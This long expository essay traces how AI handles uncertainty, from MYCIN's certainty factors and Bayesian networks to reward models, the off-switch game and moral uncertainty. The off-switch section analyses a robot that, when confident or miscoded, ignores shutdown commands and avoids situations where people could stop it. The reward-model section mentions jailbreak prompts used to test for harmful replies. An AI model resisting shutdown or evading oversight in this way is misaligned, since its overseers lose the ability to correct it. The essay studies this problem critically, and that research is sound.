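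Message passing is fast and exact if there is only one path between any two nodes. Suppose Mrs. Gibbons also tends to call after earthquakes, whether or not the alarm rings. Her call could then affect the earthquake node by two routes, and simple message passing would count it twice. The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a solution in 1988. Their method links parents that share a child, adds further links to break up long loops, and groups the nodes into overlapping clusters called cliques. The cliques form a tree, and messages can pass along it without counting the same evidence twice.

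The computation within a clique grows exponentially with the clique's size, and a tangled graph can force almost all the variables into one clique. *An Implementation of a Method for Computing the Uncertainty in Inferred Probabilities (2013)* notes that no single algorithm is efficient for all networks. In 1990 Gregory Cooper, who had earlier helped test MYCIN with rounded CFs, proved that exact inference is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time on the worst networks, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Later work showed that even guaranteeing a good approximation is NP-hard in general.

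Designers therefore relied on the structure of particular problems. Pathfinder, which diagnoses lymph-node diseases, has a single disease node linked to more than 100 features. Given a particular disease, the features separate into small clusters. According to *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), a reposted account of the system, Pathfinder could usually calculate the probabilities of all the diseases in less than a second.

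Sampling is the usual alternative. The simplest version simulates events from cause to effect and keeps only the runs that match the evidence. For Holmes, about one run in 40,000 would contain both calls and the newscast, and about one in 70 million would also contain a burglary. Better methods fix the evidence in advance and weight each run by how well it fits that evidence. Heckerman and Shwe (2013) used such methods in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* on a medical network with 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. Each case took up to three hours on an early-1990s desktop computer.

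### Pathfinder's change of method

At the first three workshops on uncertainty in AI, some researchers argued that the choice of method made little difference in large real systems. The rounding experiment on MYCIN gave this claim some support, but Pathfinder's builders had reason to doubt it. Their early program used a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory. When they switched it to Bayes' theorem without telling their pathology expert, he exclaimed after a few cases, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

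Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a reposted paper from the 1980s, describes a formal test. All three methods used the same probabilities from the expert, Bharat Nathwani, and covered 51 diseases:

- Simple Bayes was the "idiot-Bayes" approach of the early programs.
- The odds-likelihood method also assumed that features were independent given the absence of each disease, as MYCIN's parallel combination does.
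- The "naive Dempster-Shafer" method treated the probability of a disease given a single feature as support for that disease, and combined the support from all the features.

Heckerman chose 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis repeated. Two confusing cases were later excluded. A junior pathologist recorded the features of each case, and Nathwani gave his own probabilities from the same list of features. He then saw the three methods' results in random order, rated them from 0 to 10, and could revise his probabilities. Heckerman measured the harm from wrong diagnoses in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death, using Nathwani's judgments of how bad each mistake would be.

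| Method | Same diagnosis as the standard (of 24) | Added risk from errors, in micromorts | Nathwani's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

The naive Dempster-Shafer method did worse than simple Bayes, by the equivalent of about one extra death per hundred patients. This shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal, but it isn't a fair test of Dempster-Shafer theory. When a feature ruled out a disease, the scheme left that disease's score unchanged, because the feature provided no support for it. A better design would have assigned support to the disease's absence. The scheme also counted each disease's prior again with every feature.

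Comparing the other two methods, simple Bayes and odds-likelihood, comes closer to testing MYCIN's assumptions. They led to equally good diagnoses. Nathwani generally preferred the simple Bayes probabilities, but the evidence for this difference was weaker, and in five cases he preferred the odds-likelihood results. Heckerman thinks simple Bayes was overconfident in those cases because features overlapped, and the extra false assumption in the odds-likelihood method partly cancelled the error. Nathwani also supplied the knowledge, the standard and the ratings, so the results may partly reflect how well each method matched his way of thinking.

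### How precise the numbers need to be

A Bayesian network needs fewer probabilities than a full table, but most of them may still be guesses. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 2013), a reposted paper from the early 1990s, describes adding random errors to Pathfinder's probabilities. On 60 textbook cases, the original network ranked the correct disease first 98.3 percent of the time. In the first study, errors of about 0.05 cut this to 70.7 percent.

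They then repeated the study, leaving probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged and adding the noise to the logarithm of the odds, so that probabilities near 0 or 1 moved less than those near 0.5. Their largest bell-curve noise still moved a probability of 0.5 by about 0.06, but the network now ranked the correct disease first 90.3 percent of the time. Most of the damage in the first study had therefore come from changing probabilities at or near 0 and 1. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.051 makes a finding 51 times as likely under that disease, and replacing a 0 makes a disease possible again after the evidence had ruled it out.

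In the mid-1990s, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues ran the largest experiments, which they reported at the time in *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (reposted 2013). They took three networks for liver and bile disease, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes, and added noise separately to the priors, the leaks and the links between causes and effects. At the lowest of three noise levels, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which would turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. They tested 273 networks in 291,200 runs and measured the average probability each gave the true diagnosis.

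With all the evidence and no noise, the average was 0.978. The noise consistently lowered performance, but by surprisingly little for errors of this size. Errors in the links did the most harm, mainly by making the networks miss diseases. A longer paper on the same project, *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996), found that recording diseases and findings as present or absent worked about as well as grading them absent, mild, moderate or severe.

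One reason for this robustness is that plentiful evidence pushes the right answer close to 0 or 1, where moderate errors change little. Another is that the researchers scored each network by the average probability it gave to the truth. Suppose a disease is present in 70 percent of similar cases. A program that always says 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A program that says 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, at random, also scores 0.58, but a physician who trusted its 1s would be wrong in 30 percent of those cases. The average squared error does differ, at 0.21 for the first program and 0.30 for the second. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their score can reward a network for reporting the wrong probabilities.

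The researchers also generated the patients from the full, noise-free network, so they knew every true diagnosis, but the structure was largely correct by construction. The results show that rough numbers can be good enough when the graph is nearly right, but not how well networks do when the graph is wrong.

Later work found more sensitivity to imprecise probabilities. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested three networks that diagnose faults in aircraft systems and found that some were more sensitive than researchers had believed. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, give a small example in which people are leaving a building and there is no smoke. Raising the prior probability that someone tampered with the fire alarm from 0.02 to 0.036 raises the probability of tampering given this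 evidence from 0.50 to 0.65.

Chan and Darwiche also show that, for a yes-no variable, changing one number in the network can multiply the odds of any answer by at most the factor by which that number's own odds changed. In the tampering example, the odds of the number and of the answer both rise by a factor of about 1.8. The same factor would move an answer of 0.99 only to about 0.994. Precision therefore matters most when the answer is uncertain, which is often when someone needs help with a decision.

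Heckerman and Shwe tested structure more directly by combining the 600-disease network's probabilities with three different sets of independence assumptions on 20 difficult hospital cases. In one case, the patient had four disorders. With noisy-OR, five diseases had probabilities above 0.5. With assumptions equivalent to MYCIN's parallel combination, 43 of the 50 leading diseases did, because diseases that explained the same findings did not compete. With simple Bayes, none did, and more precise probabilities could not have corrected its assumption that a patient has only one disease. Noisy-OR agreed best with the autopsies overall, but in three single-disorder cases it ranked the true diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th.

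### How the community changed its mind

In an influential 1969 paper, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes argued that people usually lack the information to assign numerical probabilities, and that it was unclear how to attach probabilities to general statements such as "all birds fly". Many AI researchers turned to logic, and builders of expert systems who needed numbers often invented their own numerical measures of uncertainty.

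PROSPECTOR, a program for finding mineral deposits, was a partial exception. Its builders at SRI International, a Californian research institute, gave each rule two likelihood ratios, one for when the premise was true and one for when it was false. But they collected these numbers rule by rule, so they often conflicted. Suppose an expert gives a premise a probability of 0.3 and a conclusion a probability of 0.01, and says that the premise multiplies the odds of the conclusion by 20, while its absence leaves them unchanged. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.17 with the premise and 0.01 without it. The weighted average is about 0.06, which conflicts with the expert's original estimate of 0.01. PROSPECTOR adjusted its calculations to hide such conflicts. The numbers in a Bayesian network can't contradict one another in this way, though they can still be wrong.

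Pearl's work on Bayesian networks began with a 1976 paper by the psychologist David Rumelhart on how people read. Readers use letters to recognise words, and also use the likely meaning of a sentence to recognise letters. Pearl noticed that neither CFs nor PROSPECTOR allowed reasoning in both directions, and looked for a way to do it with ordinary probability.

Probabilists were still a minority in AI. According to Parsons's *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* (2009), a group who felt their views on probability weren't getting a fair hearing held the first conference on the subject in 1985. Most of the field thought that probability needed too much computation and data. The blog post *Funny AI history fact* (2007) quotes Ray Solomonoff, one of AI's founders, as saying that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence voted around 1984 that probability was irrelevant to AI, and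 that the conference began as a protest. Parsons does not mention a vote.

The meeting included both supporters and opponents of probability. Spiegelhalter spoke about predictive expert systems, Heckerman presented his analysis of CFs, and Glenn Shafer compared Bayesian methods with belief functions. Zadeh (1985) argued in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* that probability theory is not sufficient. One of his examples was the question of how likely it is that Mary is "not very young", given only a vague statement about her age.

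The same year, SRI's Peter Cheeseman called the rival schemes unnecessary in his paper *In Defense of Probability* (1985). He relied partly on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that degrees of belief must follow the laws of probability if they are single numbers, agree with logic when we are certain, do not depend on the order of the evidence, and meet a few similar conditions. A supporter of belief functions can reject the single-number condition, since belief functions use two numbers, belief and plausibility.

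Cheeseman replied with the example of a machine that prints digits. Before seeing any output, we give a 7 a probability of 0.1. After seeing 10,000 digits, of which 1,000 were 7s, we still give it 0.1. Our evidence is now much better, but if we have to bet on the next digit, the bet should be the same. The difference in evidence matters only if we can gather more before betting, and then we can describe it with a probability distribution over the possible frequencies of 7s. This is a good answer for someone who must choose at once, but Cheeseman also concedes by it that a user can't judge from 0.1 alone how much evidence is behind it.

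In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) claimed that probability could do anything the alternatives could do, and do it better.

These arguments probably did not settle the matter by themselves. Cox had published his theorem in 1946 and Barclay Adams his criticism of CFs in 1976, but CFs still became the standard method in rule-based systems. Researchers could answer the complaint about data with arguments, but they needed a working algorithm to answer the one about computation. Henrion attributes the shortage of large published networks in the 1980s partly to how recently practical algorithms had appeared. Once these algorithms existed, researchers built MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, and companies could buy general software such as HUGIN.

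Speed alone can't explain the change either, because CFs were faster than any network. The difference was that a program could now handle the alarm and the earthquake correctly with a reasonable amount of computation, and critics had argued on theoretical grounds that such cases were the ones to get right. Experiments had less influence than one might expect. Heckerman's test of three methods had 24 usable cases from one field, and the large studies of imprecision came after many researchers had chosen networks.

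By the early 1990s Shortliffe, one of the inventors of certainty factors, had changed his position. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, recommended belief networks as a promising way to build expert systems. Others took longer to accept them. The ideas had hardly spread beyond the researchers who developed them, probably because they were hard to understand, so Charniak (1991) wrote a tutorial.

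### What the networks could not do

A network covers only the possibilities its builder lists. Pathfinder's later version treats 63 diseases as a complete list and assumes that exactly one is present. Suermondt (2013), in *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System*, defends the single-disease assumption, arguing that two diseases almost always occupy different lymph nodes or different parts of one node, which a pathologist can examine separately. But in the two cases that Heckerman dropped from his test, simple Bayes gave every disease a probability of 0, so either a recorded feature was wrong, a 0 in the tables was wrong, or the disease was missing from the list. A network can include an entry for "something else", but someone has to specify how likely each finding would be under it.

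Pathologists have textbooks that list the diseases of the lymph node, but no one has such a list of what a patient might want from treatment. If the builder of a network leaves out a preference, that preference has a probability of 0, and nothing the patient says can raise it.

Building a network also takes a great deal of expert time, because someone has to choose the variables, arrows and numbers. Pathfinder needed thousands of judgments for one small branch of medicine. Cheeseman suggested in 1985 that programs should learn from data instead, because he had seen experts give completely different estimates for the same thing on different occasions. Researchers developed ways to learn Bayesian networks from data, but much larger neural networks later replaced them for images and language.

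Today's language models still use probability to predict each token, but they have no diagram showing which variables depend on which that a physician could inspect and correct. If a Bayesian network gives a 0.7 chance that a patient would accept surgery, we can check its arrows to see whether it treats two remarks from the same worried relative as independent evidence, which we can't do if a language model gives the same figure.

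## Separating evidence from stakes, in MYCIN and in reward models

One of MYCIN's rules suggested treating burned patients for Pseudomonas, although several other bacteria can infect a burn. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team gave Pseudomonas extra weight because it is aggressive, often kills, and resists most common antibiotics. The rule's certainty factor (CF) therefore reflected the danger of missing the organism as well as the chance that the patient had it. Reward models, which score a language model's answers, also combine different considerations in one number, and researchers have recently tried to separate them.

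### How danger got into the certainty factors

The MYCIN team acknowledged that most of its certainty factors (CFs) mixed probability with costs and benefits, and also reflected how much a rule's author trusted it. One rule applied only when the program already suspected Pseudomonas. If the patient also had ecthyma gangrenosum, a kind of skin sore, the rule gave "even greater importance" to the conclusion that Pseudomonas was the cause. The sores are evidence of the infection and may also mean it is severe, and a reader can't tell from the rule which of these the added weight was for.

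During the argument over small CFs in February 1976, Shortliffe suggested that the meningitis rules should distinguish IDENT, the organism's identity, from COVERFOR, the decision to choose drugs that work against it. Carli Scott, who summarised the discussion for the group, thought this matched what physicians do. They add up many small clinical signs and then decide whether the total is enough to cover for an organism, whatever the laboratory evidence suggests. Scott also pointed out that a cutoff makes sense for COVERFOR, since the program must either cover for an organism or not. Bruce Buchanan wanted the change as soon as possible, partly because it would clarify the basis for MYCIN's recommendations.

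The proposal would have kept a decision to treat for an organism from being mistaken for a belief about the organism's identity. But a CF for COVERFOR would still have combined how likely the organism was with how dangerous it was. In 1984 the team still described most CFs as this kind of mixture.

### Giving the danger its own number

Decision theory separates the two. Suppose a burned patient has a 0.05 probability of a Pseudomonas infection (the figures are invented). Leaving the infection untreated is a loss of 100, and giving the drug is a loss of 2 whether or not the infection is there. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the physician should treat, even though the patient probably doesn't have the infection. In general:

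treat if the probability is above (loss from treating) / (loss from leaving the infection untreated)

Here the threshold is 2/100, or 0.02.

An influence diagram builds this calculation into a Bayesian network. The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the method in the early 1980s. Besides the usual nodes for uncertain events, the diagram has decision nodes for choices and a utility node for how good or bad each outcome is. Here, arrows run from "Pseudomonas" to "culture result", and from both "Pseudomonas" and "treat" to the utility node. If the result arrives before the physician has to choose, another arrow runs from "culture result" to "treat". The program then finds the choice with the lowest expected loss for each possible result.

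Now suppose that the author of a rule can enter only one number, and that the program treats for anything above MYCIN's cutoff of 0.2. The honest figure of 0.05 is too low, so the author writes 0.39 instead. (This example treats the number as a probability, which a CF is not, but the difficulty is the same.)

As long as only the evidence changes, using 0.39 with a threshold of 0.2 leads to the same decisions as using the true probability with a threshold of 0.02, because the odds are 12.25 times higher for both the probability and the threshold. If a test result halves the odds, the true probability falls to 0.026 and the inflated one to 0.24, so both stay above their thresholds and treatment continues. If a result divides the odds by ten, both fall below their thresholds and treatment stops.

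The inflated number fails when something else changes:

- A patient with damaged kidneys might suffer a loss of 8 from the drug. The physician should now wait, because the expected loss from waiting is still 5, but the program sees 0.39 and treats.
- A hospital might count its cases, find Pseudomonas in one burned patient in twenty, and correct the rule to 0.05. The correction is accurate, but the program now leaves a deadly infection untreated.
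- A programmer might add the proper losses and forget to lower the 0.39. The danger then counts twice, and the program will give any drug with a loss below 39.

The author's doubt about the rule matters differently, because it can make further study useful. Suppose the author thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09. The average is 0.05, so the physician should still treat if the decision must be made now. But if a study could first show which figure is right, the physician would wait at 0.01, for an expected loss of 1, and treat at 0.09, for a loss of 2. The average loss would fall from 2 to 1.5. An author who was sure of 0.05 would gain nothing from the study. An influence diagram can represent the doubt with an extra node for the true figure, but only if the builder thinks to add it.

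The builder also has to get the losses from someone. Pathfinder's builders found this hard enough that they used their own expert's losses. Still, a patient who disagrees with a loss of 2 can find the number and change it.

### From choices to a score

MYCIN's experts supplied numbers, whereas the people who train a reward model usually just choose between two answers. Most reward models turn these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers:

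probability that a rater prefers A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. If raters pick A 70 percent of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and the difference is about 0.85.

A 70 percent preference for A over B can come about in different ways. Every rater might choose A seven times out of ten, or 70 percent of raters might always choose A and the other 30 percent always choose B. Developers could tell these cases apart by asking each rater twice. In the first case, a rater would repeat the same choice 58 percent of the time, assuming the two answers were independent. In the second, a rater would always repeat it. But training data typically doesn't record who made each choice, and both cases lead to the same reward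 difference of 0.85.

Using the score as a reward also treats agreement as importance. If 99 percent of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the scores differ by 4.6. If 70 percent prefer an answer that warns about a dangerous combination of drugs, the scores differ by only 0.85. MYCIN's developers raised a belief because an organism was dangerous, while here a trivial improvement gets a large reward because almost all raters agree on it.

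### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, including who the rater is, what instructions they followed and what mistakes they made. Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the company trains the chatbot on users' choices, it will mention the grant less, and the students who need it may not learn how they could afford college.

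Suppose that 80 percent of users lose 1 unit from reading about the grant and 20 percent gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units, but four out of five choices favor leaving the grant out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This rule can produce odd results. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C, so B has the highest average, 70 percent. Without C in the data, A would have won. Raters can also gain by lying, since A would win if the larger group pretended to like B least.

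The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context affects every answer in the same random way. But the researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from choices alone, however many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

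As a remedy, they propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each reply. One version gives an average and a spread, and the other assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. They tested both on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had picked the more helpful reply in half the pairs and the less harmful reply in the other half. The models had no information about which standard applied to which pair. The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, to check whether each model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

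| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

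The "cautious" versions judged each reply by a low score that it had a 99 percent chance of exceeding. A reply that was helpful but harmful had a wide range of possible scores, so this method lowered its score sharply.

The new models' scores reflected the conflict between the two standards. In the version with an average and a spread, differences between replies explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined. However, when the researchers used the average scores, both new models scored harmful replies higher more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from the cautious rule, a judgment about stakes that the designers added.

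Caution would not reliably help the students either. If leaving out the grant counts as 0 for everyone, the worst result of mentioning it is the richer students' loss of 1, so a cautious model leaves it out. But we could equally count mentioning the grant as 0 for the poorer students and leaving it out as a loss of 20, and then a cautious model mentions it. Each student would make the same choices under both descriptions, so the training data can't show which to use.

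### What the spread of scores means

Later work supports the criticism of single scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models assign similar rewards whether raters agree or disagree about a pair of answers, while models that output distributions can identify the divisive answers.

One approach is to train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call such a set "pairwise calibrated". If 70 percent of raters prefer A, models with 70 percent of the total weight should prefer A. They proved that a small set can come close to this, although finding a perfect one is computationally hard. Developers could then show users several answers or let them choose a model that suits them. But this assumes that each rater has a fixed preference.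 If everyone leans slightly towards A, the set will still represent them as two opposed groups. Halpern and colleagues accept that infinitely many mixtures of opinion would produce the same choices, and don't try to recover the true one.

Giving each answer an average score and a spread creates a similar problem. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every predicted choice unchanged. They solve this by adding two labels to each answer, which in effect record whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good.

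Suppose we put the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" at 0 and 1 on the scale of scores. If an answer has a 69 percent chance of being acceptable and a 31 percent chance of being good, its score must have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 60 and 40 percent, the average is the same but the standard deviation is about 2. Two labels are enough because the average and the standard deviation are the only two unknowns.

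On one dataset with split votes, the best version of this method chose the right answer 82.1 percent of the time on a standard test, against 71.7 percent for Bradley-Terry. On a second test, it scored 56.3 percent, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3. The extra labels came from other reward models and from language models used as judges. The gains may therefore come partly from those models' ability to recognize good answers, and the labels are at best indirect evidence of how much people disagree.

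A bell curve can't represent two opposed camps, because it has only one peak. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by gradually turning random noise into a score, much as some programs generate images. Repeating the process 32 times gives a distribution that can have any shape. They compared the model's scores with a dataset in which several people had rated the same answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. About 24 percent of the answers received both low and high ratings. The model's scores fell into separate groups for 63 percent of these, but also for 38 percent of the answers that people roughly agreed about. Separate groups of scores are therefore only weak evidence that people disagree about a particular answer.

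The distributions were more useful for deciding when not to trust the model than for improving its choices. On one test, Wang and colleagues set aside the 30 percent of cases where the model was least sure which answer was better, and accuracy on the rest rose by between 4.6 and 7.3 percentage points. When the model had to choose every time, penalising answers with a wide spread raised accuracy by less than half a point.

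Researchers also disagree about what the spread represents. Siththaranjan and colleagues mean it to represent differences in hidden context, which would remain even with unlimited data. *Z-Reward* (2026), which describes a reward model for generated images, treats the distribution as the model's uncertainty, not the spread of opinion among raters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents the same distribution as both a measure of the model's confidence and a way to capture disagreement. MYCIN had the same difficulty with an author's doubts. Developers should collect more examples if a wide spread means that the model has seen too few. But if it means that people want different things, more examples won't narrow it, and someone has to decide whose preference the answer should follow.

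### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about what people want can also affect whether a machine lets them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

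Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth -10. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person knows the action's true value, they will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to them has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by deferring because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

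Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person. It always gains if it thinks its planned action could be either good or bad, and gains nothing if it is certain which. The result depends on the robot treating the person's choice as evidence. If it expects the person to press the switch at random, it has no reason to wait.

People also make mistakes. If the person in the example decides wrongly 10 percent of the time, deferring is worth 5, which is still better than acting. With these equal payoffs, a robot that favours acting should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 percent sure would ignore someone who makes mistakes 5 percent of the time. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking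 to preschool switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

The argument fails if the robot is confident and wrong. Suppose the true chances are still 0.6 and 0.4, but the robot starts out 99.9 percent sure that the action is good. It acts at once and gets 2 on average, whereas deferring to a person who is wrong 5 percent of the time would have been worth 5.5. The person is 19 times as likely to reach for the switch if the action is bad, but even after seeing this happen, the robot would still be 98 percent sure that the action is good.

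*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017; conference version 2018) illustrates this criticism with a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the more general theory behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50 to the person, and a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers have put a plus sign in the robot's reward function where there should be a minus. With the error, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, which is enough to make the arrangement worse than having no robot.

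Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers force the robot to obey shutdown commands, the person can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it doesn't, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will avoid situations where people can give the shutdown command, if it can. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. Designers would then need to get only one simple part right, instead of every prior and reward.

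*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, replies that CIRL's inventors never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions, and that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the effects of a wrong model to future work. These replies are fair to the original paper, but they don't remove the difficulty. People want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, and a mistaken reward function is one of the most likely failures.

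The post also shows that the result depends on the game having one round and on advice taking none of the person's time. Over 100 rounds, a robot told to shut down may pause and propose something else, because it could still be useful later. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this. If questions take time, the robot will sometimes act without asking, but few people would want an assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug.

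Other researchers have tried to make deference depend less on the robot's estimate of what is good. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi assigns separate utilities to deference, keeping the switch available, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, in strict order of priority. The task's value can't outweigh deferring to people, however sure the system is that the task is valuable. An error in the part that handles deference could still be disastrous, but designers would know which part needed the most checking.

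### What each system keeps apart

The off-switch game keeps the robot's best estimate separate from its uncertainty, but it uses a single payoff for everything the robot might be wrong about. A person who stops a robot from giving a patient a drug may know that the patient is allergic to it or that the patient doesn't want it. The robot can't tell from being switched off alone whether it was wrong about a fact or a preference.

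| System | What it separates | What it still combines |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's certainty factors | Support for different organisms | Probability, danger and the author's trust in the rule |
| Influence diagram | Probability and utility | An estimate and doubt about that estimate, unless the builder adds a node |
| Single-score reward model | Better and worse answers | Agreement among raters and strength of preference |
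| Reward model with a distribution | Average score and spread | Often, disagreement among people and the model's lack of data |
| Robot in the off-switch game | Expected payoff and uncertainty about it | Uncertainty about facts and about what the person wants |

None of the reward models has an equivalent of the utility node, where someone states how much an outcome matters. Developers could ask raters both which answer they prefer and how much is at stake for them, but would then have to decide whether one rater's "very important" means the same as another's.

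## Assigning credences to moral theories

A doctor may know exactly what a treatment will do and what the patient wants, and still be unsure whether the patient's wellbeing matters more than honesty. Some philosophers would handle this doubt by giving each moral theory a probability, much as a diagnostician does for each possible disease.

### Expected choiceworthiness

The standard proposal comes from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*. A person has a credence in each of several theories, and each theory assigns every option a choiceworthiness, a number for how strong the reasons are to choose it. The person should pick the option with the highest average score, weighted by the credences:

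expected choiceworthiness = the sum, over all theories, of credence in the theory × the option's score on that theory

This is the expected-utility formula from decision theory, with moral theories in place of diseases. As an illustration, suppose a doctor can either trick a frightened patient into accepting a treatment that would help, or explain it honestly, in which case the patient will probably refuse. The doctor has a credence of 0.7 in a theory on which only wellbeing counts and 0.3 in a theory that puts honesty first.

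| Option | Wellbeing theory (0.7) | Honesty theory (0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: deceive | 10 | -20 | 1.0 |
| Y: explain | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |

A doctor who followed only the more likely theory, the wellbeing theory, would choose deception. A doctor who weighted both theories by their probability would choose honesty, because honesty is only slightly worse than deception on the wellbeing theory, while deception is very bad on the honesty theory.

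MacAskill and colleagues support this kind of trade-off with a case in which the sensible choice is wrong under every theory. Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole dose would bring Anne to a welfare of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half a dose each would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. If it counts for nothing, she should give Anne the whole dose, and if it counts fully, she should give it to Charlotte. She is therefore certain that splitting the dose is slightly wrong. But splitting has an expected score of 73.5, compared with 50 for each of the other options, and most people would think her reckless not to split.

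They also argue that moral and factual doubts are often hard to tell apart. Someone may be unsure whether it is wrong to eat chickens without knowing whether the doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter morally. It would be strange if that person had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

### Should moral doubt affect action at all?

The philosopher Brian Weatherson and others think that what we ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, regardless of what we believe. One of their arguments is that a good doctor cares about the patient's health and about telling the truth. A doctor who instead calculates the chance of "doing wrong" seems to care about rightness for its own sake, which critics call a fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about doing right as well as about things like health and honesty.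 They argue that someone who became convinced that deception was wrong, but whose concerns didn't change, would also be lacking something.

Another objection is that a person who is unsure about moral theories may also be unsure about the rule for weighing them, and would then need a further rule, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues stop the regress by treating their rule as a requirement of rationality that applies even to people who doubt it. A critic can fairly ask why morality itself doesn't also apply to people who doubt it, which would stop the regress one step earlier.

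The objectors' view is hard to use. A programmer cannot implement the instruction "do whatever is in fact right", and a programmer who builds in one favourite theory is still deciding under uncertainty, without considering what happens if the theory is false.

### Comparing scales

The doctor's example assumes that the two theories' scores are on the same scale. Dividing all the honesty theory's scores by ten preserves its ranking of the options and the relative sizes of the differences between them. But X then scores -2 and Y scores 0.5 on that theory, so the expected scores become 6.4 for X and 4.35 for Y, and the doctor should deceive the patient. To choose between the original and rescaled scores, we need to know how bad a deception is in units of wellbeing, and neither theory provides that conversion.

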